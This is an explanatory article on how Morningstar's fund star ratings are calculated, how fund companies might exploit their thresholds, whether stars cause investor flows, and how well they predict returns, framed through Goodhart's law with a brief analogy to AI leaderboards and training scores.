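# What published fund star ratings teach about scores that can be seen and optimized

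## How is a fund's star rating worked out?

The Morningstar Rating for funds, commonly known as the star rating, grades an investment fund's past results from one to five stars. The rating dates from 1985, according to Morningstar's *Our history*, and the research company recalculates it every month. A fund gets many stars if its return over the last three to ten years, after a deduction for volatility, was high compared with the returns of similar funds. The full formula is public, so anyone who runs a fund can work out in advance what would raise its rating.

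The star rating began as a way to sort funds. In the mid-1980s the number of US mutual funds passed 1,000, too many for an investor or adviser to research individually. Investors mostly judged funds by their performance over a quarter or calendar year, and many performance tables ignored costs, although sales charges often ran as high as 8.5%. Mansueto adopted the view of academics at the time that only longer records mean much, and set a minimum of three years. This account comes from *The Morningstar Rating for Funds* (Phillips, 2018) by Don Phillips, a longtime Morningstar executive, who describes the stars as "a grade, not a prediction".

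### Funds, fees and share classes

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and buys stocks, bonds and other securities with it. The *2026 Investment Company Fact Book*, published by the industry's trade association, the Investment Company Institute (ICI), reports that the United States had 8,030 mutual funds holding $31.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Another 4,813 exchange-traded funds (ETFs) held $13.4 trillion. An ETF also pools investors' money, but its shares trade on a stock exchange.

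The company that manages a fund takes its fee out of the pool, so investors never see a bill. A fund's expense ratio is its yearly running costs as a percentage of its assets, as defined in *Mutual Fund and ETF Fees and Expenses*, a guide by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Morningstar's *US Fund Fee Study* (2026) puts the average expense ratio, weighted by assets, at 0.32% in 2025, which comes to $32 million a year on a fund of $10 billion. If the fund doubles in size and the rate holds, that amount doubles too, while the work of choosing what to buy grows much less. Fund companies therefore care a great deal about fund flow, the net money that enters or leaves a fund.

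Many funds sell several share classes. All the classes own the same portfolio, but each has its own fees, so investors in a class with higher fees earn lower returns (SEC, *Updated Investor Bulletin*, 2021). Morningstar rates each class separately, so one fund can have four stars in one class and three in another.

### Targets, proxies and Goodhart's law

Someone who picks a fund by its stars wants good returns in the years ahead. Those returns are the target, meaning what the user of a score actually wants. Nobody can measure them on the day of the purchase, so the stars serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target. An optimizer is any person or process that changes its behaviour to raise the score, in this case a fund manager or a fund company. Gaming means raising the proxy without raising the target. The same terms apply to artificial intelligence, where the target may be a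 useful model and the proxy may be a place on a public ranking, or the score that one model gives another model's answers during training. The optimizer is then the developer or the training process.

Economists had a name for this kind of trouble before Morningstar existed. In July 1975 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, gave a paper on British monetary policy at a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia published it the next year as *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. Central banks had found statistical relations between the money supply and the rest of the economy and had begun to use them to guide policy, but the relations then broke down. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would account for some of that. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart recalls being struck that the worst breakdowns came in the very measures the central banks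 had chosen to guide policy. This prompted Goodhart to remark, as a passing joke, that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

People now use Goodhart's law more loosely, to mean that a measure tends to become less reliable once people act to raise it. The tendency has exceptions, because some ways of raising a score are exactly what its users want. Phillips thinks the stars' greatest benefit may be that they encourage managers to cut costs and avoid wild risks, much as grades encourage students to work. The argument is hard to fault on costs, because a company that lowers a fund's fees raises both investors' returns and the fund's score. The worry is about ways of earning the same stars that do nothing for investors.

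### Categories and the style box

Morningstar compares a fund only with other funds in its category, a group of funds that hold similar things. Without such groups the grade would mostly record which market had a good run. When interest rates fall, bond funds can beat stock funds for months or years for reasons that have nothing to do with anybody's skill, as Morningstar (2023) points out in the document that sets out the rating. (Until June 2002 the comparison groups were much broader.)

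The categories date from 1996 and were introduced because funds' own descriptions had proved a poor guide to what they held. Many funds claimed to seek "growth", but some of those held established blue-chip companies while others held small ones. Morningstar (2025) now lists well over a hundred categories for the United States, some as narrow as Ohio municipal bonds. It assigns each fund to a category based on its average holdings over the past three years, and reviews every category at least once a year. A statistical filter flags possible moves, analysts accept or reject them, and the fund's representatives can appeal.

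Nine of the categories for US stock funds come from the style box, a three-by-three grid that Morningstar drew up in 1992. The rows sort stocks by company size. Large companies make up the top 70% of the market's total value, mid-sized companies the next 20%, and small ones the rest. The columns run from value (cheap relative to measures such as earnings, book value and sales) through blend to growth (profits and sales rising fast). To choose a stock's column, Morningstar gives it a value score and a growth score, each from 0 to 100, and subtracts the value score from the growth score. For a large company, a result of about 25 or more normally means growth and about −15 or less means value. Morningstar then finds the fund's square by averaging the positions of its stocks, weighted by how much of each it owns.

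So a fund that holds large, expensive, fast-growing companies is rated only against other large-growth funds. It doesn't have to beat the market or even make money. A fund that lost 5% a year would get five stars for that period if nine-tenths of its category did worse.

### From monthly returns to a single number

The calculation starts with the fund's total return for each month: the change in the value of a share, with any payouts reinvested. Ongoing fees have already come out of that figure. Morningstar then removes what an investor could have earned without taking any risk, which for dollar funds it takes from three-month US Treasury bills:

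$$ER_t = \frac{1+TR_t}{1+RF_t} - 1$$

Here TR is the fund's total return in month t, RF the risk-free return, and ER the excess return. A fund that gains 2% in a month when Treasury bills pay 0.3% has an excess return of about 1.7%.

The next step turns 36, 60 or 120 of these monthly figures into one yearly figure, the Morningstar Risk-Adjusted Return, or MRAR:

$$MRAR(2) = \left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+ER_t)^{-2}\right]^{-12/2} - 1$$

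T is the number of months. The exponent −2 turns each month's return into a number that grows quickly as the return gets worse. These numbers are averaged. Raising the average to the power −1/2 converts it back into a monthly return, and raising the result to the power 12 makes it yearly.

In an example from the methodology document, a fund's monthly excess return is equally likely to be −4%, 2% or 8%, so the plain average is 2%. Raising the three outcomes (0.96, 1.02 and 1.08) to the power −2 gives 1.085, 0.961 and 0.857. Their average is 0.968, and 0.968 to the power −1/2 is 1.0165. The formula therefore treats the fund as equivalent to a guaranteed excess return of 1.65% a month, which is 0.35 percentage points below the plain average because the fund's returns vary.

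The reasoning comes from expected utility theory, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. The model investor's satisfaction rises with return, but each further gain adds less than the one before, so a loss hurts more than a gain of equal size pleases. Moving from a 20% loss to zero is worth nearly twice as much to this investor as moving from zero to a 20% gain. MRAR is the riskless return that would leave the investor exactly as satisfied, on average, as the fund's actual returns did. How much the investor dislikes risk depends on one parameter, gamma:

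$$u(1+ER) = -\frac{(1+ER)^{-\gamma}}{\gamma}$$

When gamma is −1, the investor doesn't mind risk and values the example fund at its plain average of 2%. When gamma is 0, the formula becomes a logarithm and the value is 1.88%, the rate at which money in the fund would compound. When gamma is 2, the value is 1.65%. Morningstar uses 2 because its analysts judged that the resulting rankings fit the risk tolerance of typical retail investors. A different gamma would put some funds in a different order.

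Morningstar had an obvious alternative in the Sharpe ratio, which divides a fund's average excess return by the standard deviation of its returns. It has an awkward property in bad markets. Take two funds that each averaged −1% a month, one with a standard deviation of 2% and the other with 4%. Their ratios are −0.5 and −0.25, and the wilder fund comes out ahead. Portfolio theory can defend this, but many retail investors find it baffling. Under MRAR more volatility always lowers the score. (Finance theorists later arrived at nearly the same formula while looking for a measure that managers could not manipulate.)

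The risk adjustment can lower a fund's return noticeably while barely changing its rank. In one of the document's examples, two funds both return 9.38% over twelve months, but the one with even monthly returns has an MRAR of 9.37% and the uneven one 9.10%. In another, Morningstar's adjustment lowers a growth fund's annual return from 10.14% to 8.72%, but its rank in the category only slips from the 52nd percentile to the 53rd. A second fund in the same example moves from the 84th to the 83rd. Two funds are too few to show how much the adjustment usually affects rank. Still, funds in one category hold similar things and should take broadly similar deductions, so raw return probably determines most of the ranking.

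### From the number to the stars

Morningstar ranks the funds in each category by MRAR and assigns stars by fixed percentages. The top 10% get five stars, the next 22.5% get four, the next 35% get three, the next 22.5% get two, and the bottom 10% get one. If a fund has nine share classes, each class counts as one-ninth of a fund, so a company can't fill more of the top 10% by issuing more classes of a good fund.

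A share class needs 36 consecutive months of returns before it gets any stars. It gets a second rating when it has 60 months and a third when it has 120. The overall rating, the one investors usually see, is a weighted average of these ratings, rounded to a whole star. The last column of the table follows from the weights.

| Months of returns | Three-year rating | Five-year rating | Ten-year rating | Weight on the latest 36 months |
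|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36–59 | 100% | – | – | 100% |
| 60–119 | 40% | 60% | – | 76% |
| 120 or more | 20% | 30% | 50% | 53% |

A fund rated three stars over ten years, two over five years and two over three years has a weighted average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.5, which rounds up to three stars overall.

For the oldest funds, the latest three years carry 53% of the weight in the overall rating, even though the ten-year rating is weighted at only 50%. This is because those three years count in all three periods. They make up all of the three-year rating (20% of the overall weight), three-fifths of the five-year rating (18%) and three-tenths of the ten-year rating (15%). For a fund between five and ten years old, they carry 76%, with 40% from the three-year rating and 36% from the five-year rating. In an old fund's record, a recent month counts about three and a half times as much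 as a month from seven years ago.

These percentages are averages, because each period's result is ranked and converted to stars before it counts. A bad month can lower one fund's rating by a star and leave another's unchanged.

### Has the formula changed since 2023?

The US calculation seems not to have changed since October 2016. The change log in Morningstar's May 2023 guide shows no later changes apart from updates to some countries' riskless rates, and that guide was still the one listed in *Methodology Documents* in September 2026. In 2016 the company stopped deducting sales charges and began to rank ETFs and ordinary mutual funds together, though its one-paragraph definition of the rating still mentions the charges. The small print on the page for William Blair's *Growth Fund* is also consistent with an unchanged method. In August 2026 it described a rating based on MRAR, with a three-year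 minimum and a top band of 10%.

Morningstar (2025) announced a new method for a separate grade, the Medalist Rating, which runs from Gold to Negative and expresses a view of a fund's prospects. The new method applies from April 2026, and Morningstar said it had "no plans" to change the stars. The old Medalist method gave out grades in fixed proportions, so a fund's medal could change because other funds had changed, which investors found frustrating. This was one of Morningstar's reasons for the overhaul, which dropped the fixed proportions for medals. The same reason applies to stars, which still use fixed proportions.

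Morningstar also keeps changing the categories. In April 2025 it replaced a single global allocation category with five graded by risk and a miscellaneous one, and in October it added twelve more categories, including Private Equity and Equity Digital Assets. A fund that moves to a new category is rated against different funds, so its stars can change even if its returns and the formula stay the same.

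### What a fund company can read off the rule

Some of these rules are useful to a company that wants more stars. It can tell years ahead when a bad month will leave the rating window. March 2020, when the pandemic lockdowns sent markets down, dropped out of every three-year rating at the end of March 2023, so funds that had lost more than their rivals that month no longer had it counted against them in that rating. A fund's age also matters. In an example from Morningstar, a fund 59 months old has five stars on its three-year record. A month later it gets a five-year rating of one star, which brings its weighted average to 2.6, and it drops to three stars overall even if its manager did nothing unusual that month.

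A manager can see from the cut-offs where a small gain counts. Funds at the 34th and 67th percentiles both have three stars for the period, so the first could fall to the 67th without losing a star. But a fund that moves from the 11th percentile to the 10th goes from four stars to five. Rounding creates more thresholds. The fund with an average of exactly 2.5 loses its third star if any of its three ratings slips. If the three-year rating drops from two stars to one, for example, the average falls to 2.3 and the overall rating to two stars.

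Morningstar rates a fund against the other funds in its category. A company can't simply choose the category, but it does choose the fund's holdings, which mostly determine it. Only the fund's representatives may appeal a placement, and Morningstar generally rejects appeals that only dispute how it has defined a category. When a fund changes category, Morningstar compares its whole record with those of the funds in the new one.

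A fund has no star rating for its first three years, though the company that runs it can watch its results during that time. Morningstar can rate a newer share class using the record of an older class of the same fund, and it marks such ratings with hollow stars. If a fund changes its strategy drastically, such as by moving from one broad class of assets to another, Morningstar may suspend its rating, and the fund then waits three years for a new one.

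Morningstar is stricter about past results for model portfolios, which are ready-made investment plans that advisers copy for their clients. A provider may submit 20 years of results from before the model entered Morningstar's database, but usually only 18 months of them count towards the stars. The other 18 months needed for a rating must come after the model enters the database, when the provider can no longer choose whether to show its results.

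## Do the stars themselves move investors' money?

Ben-David, Li and colleagues report in *Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations* (2020) that over a typical two-year period, a five-star fund takes in new money worth more than 75% of its starting assets, and a one-star fund loses more than a third of its starting assets. The pattern was stable among US stock funds from 1991 to 2018. At the industry's average fee of 0.32%, a $1 billion fund that takes in $750 million of new money earns its company another $2.4 million a year.

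The 75% may be too high for active funds, whose managers pick investments rather than copy an index. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?*, studied active US stock funds from 1997 to 2011. Five-star funds took in an average of 1.14% of their assets a month, which compounds to about 31% over two years. One-star funds lost an average of 1.54% a month, which also compounds to about 31%.

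Good returns raise a fund's rating and also attract investors directly, so these figures don't show that the stars caused the flows. People who had never heard of Morningstar and bought whatever had done well would produce much the same pattern. To separate the effect of the stars from the effect of returns, economists have looked for cases where a fund's stars changed but its record hardly did.

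### What happens when a fund gains or loses a star

An event study estimates the effect of an event with a known date by comparing what happened afterward with a prediction of what would have happened without it. Del Guercio and Tkac (2001) used this method on 3,388 US stock funds between November 1996 and October 1999. They estimated how much money each fund would normally have attracted and compared that with what it received after a rating event.

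A fund's first rating is convenient to study because its date depends on the fund's age, not on what the manager has been doing. A first rating of five stars brought in an extra $26 million over six months, 53% above the expected flow. First ratings of three or four stars had little or no effect, according to Financial Planning's *Oh, Those Stars in Your Eyes*, a news report on the research. An upgrade from four stars to five brought in $44 million, 35% above normal. The upgrade's effect was larger in dollars but smaller as a percentage because these funds were already attracting more money.

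Del Guercio and Tkac studied more than 10,000 rating changes in the published version of *Star Power* (2008) and concluded that investors were responding to the change in stars, not to the change in performance behind it. In one of their comparisons, funds that climbed in the rankings without gaining a star had flows statistically indistinguishable from normal, as Huang, Li and Weng note in *Star Ratings and the Incentives of Mutual Funds* (2020). Investors also withdrew money after downgrades, some of it in the same month. This was surprising because studies comparing different funds at one time had found little sign that investors punished poor performance.

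The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Huang and colleagues cite Del Guercio and Tkac for an effect of 53% to 61% from a four-to-five-star upgrade, well above the 35% reported in 2001. Any such figure also depends on the estimate of normal flow. A fund that has just gained a star has usually had good recent returns, and if the estimate doesn't fully account for them, some of their effect will be attributed to the star.

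### Funds on either side of a cut-off

In a category of 1,000 funds, the fund ranked 100th gets five stars and the fund ranked 101st gets four, though their records may be almost identical. Investors who cared only about returns would put about the same amount of money into each. If the five-star fund attracts much more, the extra star is probably the reason.

This method is called regression discontinuity. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2015), in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, applied it to monthly data on nearly every mutual fund operating between December 1996 and August 2009, leaving index funds out of the flow estimates. In simplified form, their equation is

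$$Flow_{t+1} = \delta D_t + \lambda R_t + \beta X_t + \eta_t$$

R is the fund's percentile rank, and λ measures the gradual rise in flow as rank improves. D is 1 for a fund above the cut-off and 0 for one below it, so δ measures the jump in flow at the cut-off. X is other fund characteristics, such as size and fees, and η is the unexplained remainder. Reuter and Zitzewitz used only share classes within five percentiles of a cut-off and compared each with others in the same category and month.

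Averaged over all four cut-offs, share classes just above a cut-off took in more money the next month than those just below, by 0.43 percentage points of their assets. With fewer controls for past returns and flows, the average difference was 0.52 points, ranging from 0.34 between one and two stars to 0.95 between four and five.

The method works only if nothing else about the funds changes abruptly at the cut-off. Perhaps funds just above it also advertise more. To check, Reuter and Zitzewitz ran the same regressions on flows in the month before the new rating could have had any effect. Only five of the ten estimates were positive, and only one differed from zero even by a lenient standard. They also found no sign of managers steering their funds just over the line. (Advertising that a company buys because its fund has gained a star would still count as part of the star's effect.)

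For funds more than five years old, the overall rating gives more weight to the five-year result than to the three-year result. A fund just above the five-star cut-off over five years and just below it over three therefore gets five stars overall, while a fund with the reverse results gets four. The first fund's manager is unlikely to be noticeably better than the second's.

The extra money keeps coming in for more than a year. At the upper two cut-offs, between three and four stars and between four and five, the gain was 0.59 points after one month, 1.75 after six, 2.34 after twelve and 2.88 after twenty-four. (The 2015 paper's introduction gives about 2.5% for six months.) The effect was stronger for small funds, young funds and funds that charged sales commissions. For funds specializing in one industry, it reached almost 14 points after two years. The journal version, *How Much Does Size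 Erode Mutual Fund Performance* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2021), estimates that having five stars rather than four adds about 6% over two years, for both stock and bond funds.

These effects are much smaller than the total difference in growth between five-star and one-star funds. Over two years, the typical five-star fund in the 2015 paper grew 23 percentage points more than others in its category, and the typical one-star fund grew 18 points less. Reuter and Zitzewitz attribute about 9 of those 41 points to the stars. Investors would have moved the rest of the money anyway, because of past returns, low fees, marketing and other things that accompany a high rating. The stars' share may be somewhat larger than this, since the later estimate for the fifth star alone is 6 points.

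In June 2002, Morningstar began ranking funds within much narrower groups, so many ratings changed even though the funds' past returns were the same as before. Reuter and Zitzewitz found that a one-star gain that month went with 4.6% more growth over the following year, the same as their estimate for all months. This is about twice the one-year effect they found at the cut-offs, and the June estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. But the June result is hard to explain without the stars, because it followed a change in the ratings rather than in past returns.

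### Do investors follow stars or risk models?

A rival view holds that investors are more sophisticated. Much of a stock fund's return comes from the market as a whole. If a fund tends to rise 12% when the market rises 10%, it has a beta of 1.2, and its manager deserves no credit for the extra gain in a good year. Investors can use the Capital Asset Pricing Model (CAPM), a standard theory of risk and return, to subtract the part of a fund's return that comes from its exposure to the market. The remainder is called alpha. The three-factor model of Eugene Fama and Kenneth French also subtracts the effects of owning small or cheap companies.

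Two influential papers from 2016 found signs that investors make the CAPM adjustment. Barber, Huang and Odean split fund returns into parts and found that investors responded less to the part that came from the market. Berk and van Binsbergen compared models by how well the sign of a fund's alpha matched the direction of its flow. The CAPM did best, and they concluded that it was the closest of the models to the one investors use. Barber and colleagues were more critical of investors, who seemed to ignore the other known sources of risk, and called it "a mystery" how ordinary people adjusted for beta at all.

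Ben-David and colleagues think that ordinary investors don't consider beta, a fund's sensitivity to the market, when they choose funds. They cite an earlier study of advertisements in a leading personal finance magazine, which found none that mentioned beta. They think investors instead chase simple signals, raw returns and stars. Each month they compared the five-star funds with equal-sized groups of the funds with the best raw returns or the highest alpha. Between 1997 and 2011 the five-star funds took in $656 billion, while the other top groups took in between $274 billion and $326 billion. Whether the ranking adjusted for risk made little difference to the total. Five-star funds averaged $3.5 billion in assets, against $1.4 billion for the whole sample, so fund size may account for some of the dollar gap.

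They also re-ran the two 2016 tests, and these results don't depend on dollar totals. For Barber, Huang and Odean's test, they simulated investors who followed only raw returns and stars and ignored risk. The test gave statistically the same result for the simulated investors as for the real ones. Investors had seemed to discount market returns because the test pooled periods when they reacted strongly to performance with periods when they reacted less. In Berk and van Binsbergen's test, the rule "buy five-star funds" matched the direction of flows better than any of the risk models did.

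Evans and Sun (2021), in *Models or Stars*, offer an explanation for the CAPM's strong results. Before June 2002, flows into retail funds were strongly correlated with CAPM alpha. After Morningstar began comparing funds of similar size and style that month, retail investors became more sensitive to three-factor alpha, which makes a similar comparison. The timing suggests that the new ratings caused the shift, rather than a change in how households thought about risk. Institutional investors in funds with the same managers and strategies followed three-factor alpha both before and after the change. Evans and Sun conclude that a better rating can lead ordinary investors to make better risk adjustments. Ben-David and colleagues say investors follow Morningstar "blindly". The 2002 evidence is consistent with both views, since investors who trust the stars adopt whatever risk adjustment Morningstar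 has built into them.

### Could the jumps be rational?

Huang and colleagues propose a model in which sensible investors make flows jump at star boundaries even though the stars contain no new information. A fund can pay for research that gives it a temporary edge. Investors can't see which funds have an edge, so they judge from past results and from how likely they think each fund is to have paid for research. A fund pays only if the fees from a better reputation are worth the cost.

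In the simplest version, the cost and benefit of research are equal, so a fund without an edge does research only some of the time. Among funds in the same group, those with better records do it less often. A better record makes an edge more likely, but doing less research makes it less likely, and these effects cancel out, so every fund in the group has the same reputation. When a fund crosses into the next group, its reputation suddenly improves and money follows. This would explain why Del Guercio and Tkac saw no unusual flow when a fund improved without gaining a star.

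If the model is right, the stars only label groups that would exist without them, and Reuter and Zitzewitz have measured a jump in reputation. Their method assumes that managers' quality doesn't jump at a cut-off, but in the model it does. The evidence from June 2002 is harder to reconcile with the model. Ben-David and colleagues found that more than half of funds changed rating that month, and that investors responded to the new ratings as strongly as they had to the old. The funds' records hadn't changed, so under the model their reputations shouldn't have changed much either. Perhaps investors learned something about managers' skill from the new comparisons, but then the stars were providing information, which the model assumes they don't.

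### Morningstar's objection, and its licences

In a 2001 interview with Financial Planning, Don Phillips, then Morningstar's managing director, called the link between stars and flows "more of a correlation than a causation". He argued that funds earn stars for what investors already look for, such as good long-term returns, and that nobody could tell whether people followed the stars or weighed those things for themselves. The first part of his argument holds up well, since Reuter and Zitzewitz attribute about four-fifths of the raw gap to causes other than the stars. But they designed their method to tell these two explanations apart, and they do find that the stars have an effect.

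Morningstar now describes the link quite differently. Its latest study of the question, *How Morningstar Ratings Affect Fund Flows*, calls rating changes "catalysts that actively direct investor capital". The page also suggests that fund managers license the ratings for their marketing.

Fund companies pay Morningstar to use its ratings. Morningstar writes in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US regulators, that "we typically charge a licensing fee to use our ratings". It advertises the licence, called Essentials, as giving clients unlimited use of its ratings and reports. Morningstar (2023) requires licensees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa to submit their use of its ratings and artwork for review. Essentials is among the largest products in the company's data business, and Morningstar singled it out for strong growth in the last quarter of 2025.

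Fund companies pay the fee to use the rating. It isn't an input to the star formula, so paying it can't buy a fifth star. But Morningstar has more to sell if investors respond to its ratings, and it rates the fund companies that pay for the licence. Its annual report lists possible conflicts of interest as a business risk, including that Morningstar runs its own funds.

### Index funds and the latest evidence

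The newest flow figures come from the same Morningstar study, which covers changes in US fund ratings from 2011 to 2025. After an upgrade in either stars or the separate Medalist Rating, funds grew by around 40% through new money. Two years after losing a star, funds had shrunk by 2%, four percentage points worse than their category. Two years after a Medalist downgrade, they had shrunk by 12%, ten points worse. Morningstar compared these funds with others in their category, which accounts for the category's popularity but not for each fund's own recent returns. The 40% is therefore closer to the raw gaps at the start of this section than to the few points that Reuter and Zitzewitz found at a cut-off.

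Index funds kept attracting money even after downgrades, probably because many investors choose them for their low costs. Still, upgraded index funds took in more than twice as much as downgraded ones over two years. In *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?*, the journal version of their paper, Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2022) also found that investors chase past performance among index funds, where there is little stock-picking skill to discover.

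Morningstar tells its shareholders that the rise of index investing may reduce the perceived value of its research on active funds. If so, a star may be worth less to a fund company now. Reuter and Zitzewitz's 2015 estimates exclude index funds and use data only through August 2009, so they can't show how much money a star moves today.

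## Do highly rated funds go on to do better?

Highly rated funds do better on average, but not by much. In the largest test, five-star stock funds beat one-star stock funds by about 0.6 percentage points a year, and other tests suggest that choosing a fund by its fees works about as well. The stars are better at identifying funds that will close or stay near the bottom. Most five-star funds lose their top rating within a few years.

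### Tests of the original formula

Blake and Morey (2000) ran an early test in *Morningstar Ratings and Mutual Fund Performance*. One part covered 635 diversified US stock funds that an investor could have bought in January 1993. They followed these funds to the end of 1997 and measured performance by the Sharpe ratio after sales charges, as Morey (2000) explains in *The Morningstar Mutual Fund Star Ratings*. When a fund closed or merged, they filled in the rest of its record with the average return of funds of the same style. Dropping the fund would have caused survivorship bias, the error that occurs when failed funds are missing from the data.

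Over the five years, funds that started with five, four or three stars did about equally well. Two-star and one-star funds did significantly worse. Only seven of the 635 funds had one star, so the one-star result means little by itself, but Blake and Morey found the same pattern in samples starting in five other years. The top-rated funds clearly beat three-star funds in only one case, the 1993 sample judged by a more elaborate risk model.

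They also ranked the funds by their past Sharpe ratios and assigned "alternative stars" in the same proportions as Morningstar's. With three years of data, these predicted worse than Morningstar's stars, but the alternative stars predicted at least as well when they were based on all ten years for the 269 funds with ten-year records. The stars' modest predictive power seems to have come from using long records, and other ways of scoring those records would have predicted about as well.

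Morey (2005), in *The Kiss Of Death*, studied how funds performed after their first five-star rating. The sample was 273 diversified US stock funds between July 1993 and July 2001, according to LeCompte's summary, *The 5-Star Kiss of Death*. In the three years after the rating, the funds' performance fell severely on several measures. Their risk rose, and they held less in momentum stocks (stocks that have recently gone up). Expenses and trading were flat or slightly lower.

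### Has the 2002 formula done better?

Morey and Aron Gottesman tested the ratings again after the June 2002 overhaul, following the 1,902 US stock funds rated at the end of that month. Over the next three years, each extra star was associated with better performance, LeCompte reports. "I didn't expect the results we got," Morey said in Kiplinger's *What Do Morningstar's Stars Really Tell Us?*, and he attributed the earlier results to flaws in the old method. He may be right, but one group of funds over one three-year period is weak evidence for that explanation.

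Morningstar published a much larger test in 2016 that covered funds around the world from January 2003 to December 2015. Each month, its researchers grouped funds by star rating and tracked each group's later returns. The table shows their results for stock funds next to Blake and Morey's. The two columns use different measures, so only the patterns within them can be compared.

| Stars at the start | Sharpe ratio, 635 US funds, 1993–97 | Average return over the next three years, stock funds worldwide, 2003–15 |
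|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.28 | 27.7% |
| Four | 0.30 | 27.3% |
| Three | 0.29 | 26.2% |
| Two | 0.23 | 25.7% |
| One | 0.20 | 25.8% |

In the older data, the drop in performance comes below three stars, but in the newer data most of the difference is above three stars, and one-star funds did almost as well as three-star funds. This may be partly because the two studies treated closed funds differently. Morningstar counted a fund in its test only until it closed, so the one-star average after three years is weighted toward funds that survived. Over five years, four-star funds did slightly better than five-star funds.

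Morningstar also ran a regression that predicted each fund's return one month ahead, holding fees and several known sources of risk constant. Five-star stock funds beat three-star funds by 0.55 percentage points a year, and one-star funds trailed three-star funds by 0.48. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The differences for bond funds were similar in size, and both were significant. Morningstar compares the short-run effect to momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning for a while. It thinks the longer-run gap probably comes from the stars' close link to fees.

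Morningstar's later test, *Rating Our Ratings* (Ptak, 2022), used data up to February 2022 to compare US funds with their category averages and with market indexes. It included closed funds where possible. Higher-rated funds were two to three times as likely as lower-rated ones to survive and beat their category's average, but even the five-star group trailed its indexes on average. The index comparison is demanding because an index has no costs, but it is close to the one facing an investor who could buy a cheap index fund.

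### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

*The Morningstar Mirage* (Grind, McGinty and Krouse, 2017), published in the Wall Street Journal in October 2017, examined thousands of funds going back to 2003. It reported that many investors take a fund's star rating as a good guide to future performance, and that "by and large, it isn't". Of the five-star funds, 12% earned five stars for the following five years and 10% earned one star, according to InvestmentNews' *Advisers* (2017). After ten years, funds that started with five stars averaged 3.0 stars, three-star funds averaged 2.5 and one-star funds averaged 1.9, according to Financial Advisor's *Morningstar Responds To Paper's Scathing Criticism Of Its Fund Ratings*.

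Morningstar replied that these numbers were evidence that its ratings worked. Phillips (2017), in *The Wall Street Journal's statistical fog*, pointed out that the groups had finished in the order of their ratings. By the Journal's count, 14% of five-star funds delivered five-star results over the next ten years. A fund picked at random has a 10% chance, so picking a five-star fund made that result 40% more likely. Jeffrey Ptak, who led Morningstar's fund research, added that five-star funds went on to earn four or five stars about seven times as often as one-star funds did (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, 2017).

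The Journal and Morningstar both had the arithmetic right. Most five-star funds don't stay at the top, but someone who buys one still has slightly better odds than someone who picks at random. The Journal's other five-year figure is harder for Morningstar to explain. Five-star funds were about as likely as any others to end up with one star, the rating that one in ten of all rated funds gets.

Morningstar told the Journal that it had always been clear the rating was "not intended to predict future performance". But Wealth Professional's *A new investigation shows how five-star funds really tend to perform* notes that the company's founder, Joe Mansueto, had spoken of "modest predictive value", and that its chief executive, Kunal Kapoor, had called the rating "a better predictor than it has ever been". Of the three descriptions, Mansueto's fits the evidence best.

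### Low ratings, high ratings and fees

A low rating is a fairly reliable warning. Morningstar (2022) found that nearly 80% of the funds with one star in February 2012 had closed or had one or two stars ten years later. The 2022 ratings used none of the months behind the 2012 ratings, so the bad results were new. Five-star funds were almost four times as likely as one-star funds to end the decade with four or five stars.

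Average returns can make low-rated funds look better than they were, because they leave out funds that closed. Kinnel (2010), in *How Expense Ratios & Star Ratings Predict Success*, followed funds from 2005 to March 2010. Among international stock funds that survived, the one-star funds had higher returns than the five-star funds. But only 13% of the one-star funds both survived and beat their peers, compared with 53% of the five-star funds. Many one-star funds had made big bets, and the few that lasted were those whose bets paid off.

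Kinnel also compared stars with fees. US stock funds in the cheapest fifth of their categories returned 3.35% a year, and those in the most expensive fifth returned 2.02%. Five-star funds returned 2.8% and one-star funds 1.6%, so the two gaps were nearly the same. For balanced funds, which mix stocks and bonds, stars predicted success better than fees did. Among five-star funds, 58% survived and beat their peers, compared with 13% of one-star funds. The figures were 50% for the cheapest fifth and 30% for the most expensive.

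In every period and fund type, the cheapest fifth of funds did better than the most expensive fifth. Five-star funds did better than one-star funds in 59 of 70 cases. Fees were the better predictor in 23 of 40 direct comparisons, even though the comparisons favored stars. Five-star and one-star funds are the top and bottom tenths, and these more extreme groups should be easier to tell apart than the top and bottom fifths used for fees.

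Fees predicted success even better in the following years. Morningstar's *Fund Fees Predict Future Success or Failure* found that 62% of the cheapest fifth of US stock funds survived and beat their category between 2010 and 2015, against 20% of the most expensive fifth. A fund's fee is known in advance and comes out of its return every year, whatever the market does. The stars partly reflect fees because Morningstar calculates them from returns after fees. But anyone can look up the fee directly, so the stars are useful only for what they add to it, and for stock funds they seem to add little.

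### Luck

Every high score is likely to contain some good luck, and luck doesn't carry over. Suppose a fund's score in each period is the sum of a lasting part, L, and a temporary part, N, that is drawn afresh each time:

$$S_1 = L + N_1, \qquad S_2 = L + N_2$$

If scores are measured in standard deviations from the average and follow a bell curve, the best forecast of the second score is

$$E[S_2 \mid S_1] = \rho S_1, \qquad \rho = \frac{Var(L)}{Var(L)+Var(N)}$$

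Here ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lasts. If ρ is 20%, a fund two standard deviations above average this time should be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above average next time. It would fall from about the top 2% of its category to about the top 34%, or from five stars to three. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can happen even if the fund's manager does nothing differently.

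The same model gives a rough estimate of how much of a star rating is luck. If ρ were 0.2, about 17% of funds in the top tenth would be there again next time. The Journal's 12% and 14% correspond to a ρ of about 0.06 and 0.12. The true values may be somewhat higher, because some funds closed, which lowers the Journal's percentages. Even so, most of the difference between a five-star fund and an average one appears to be temporary.

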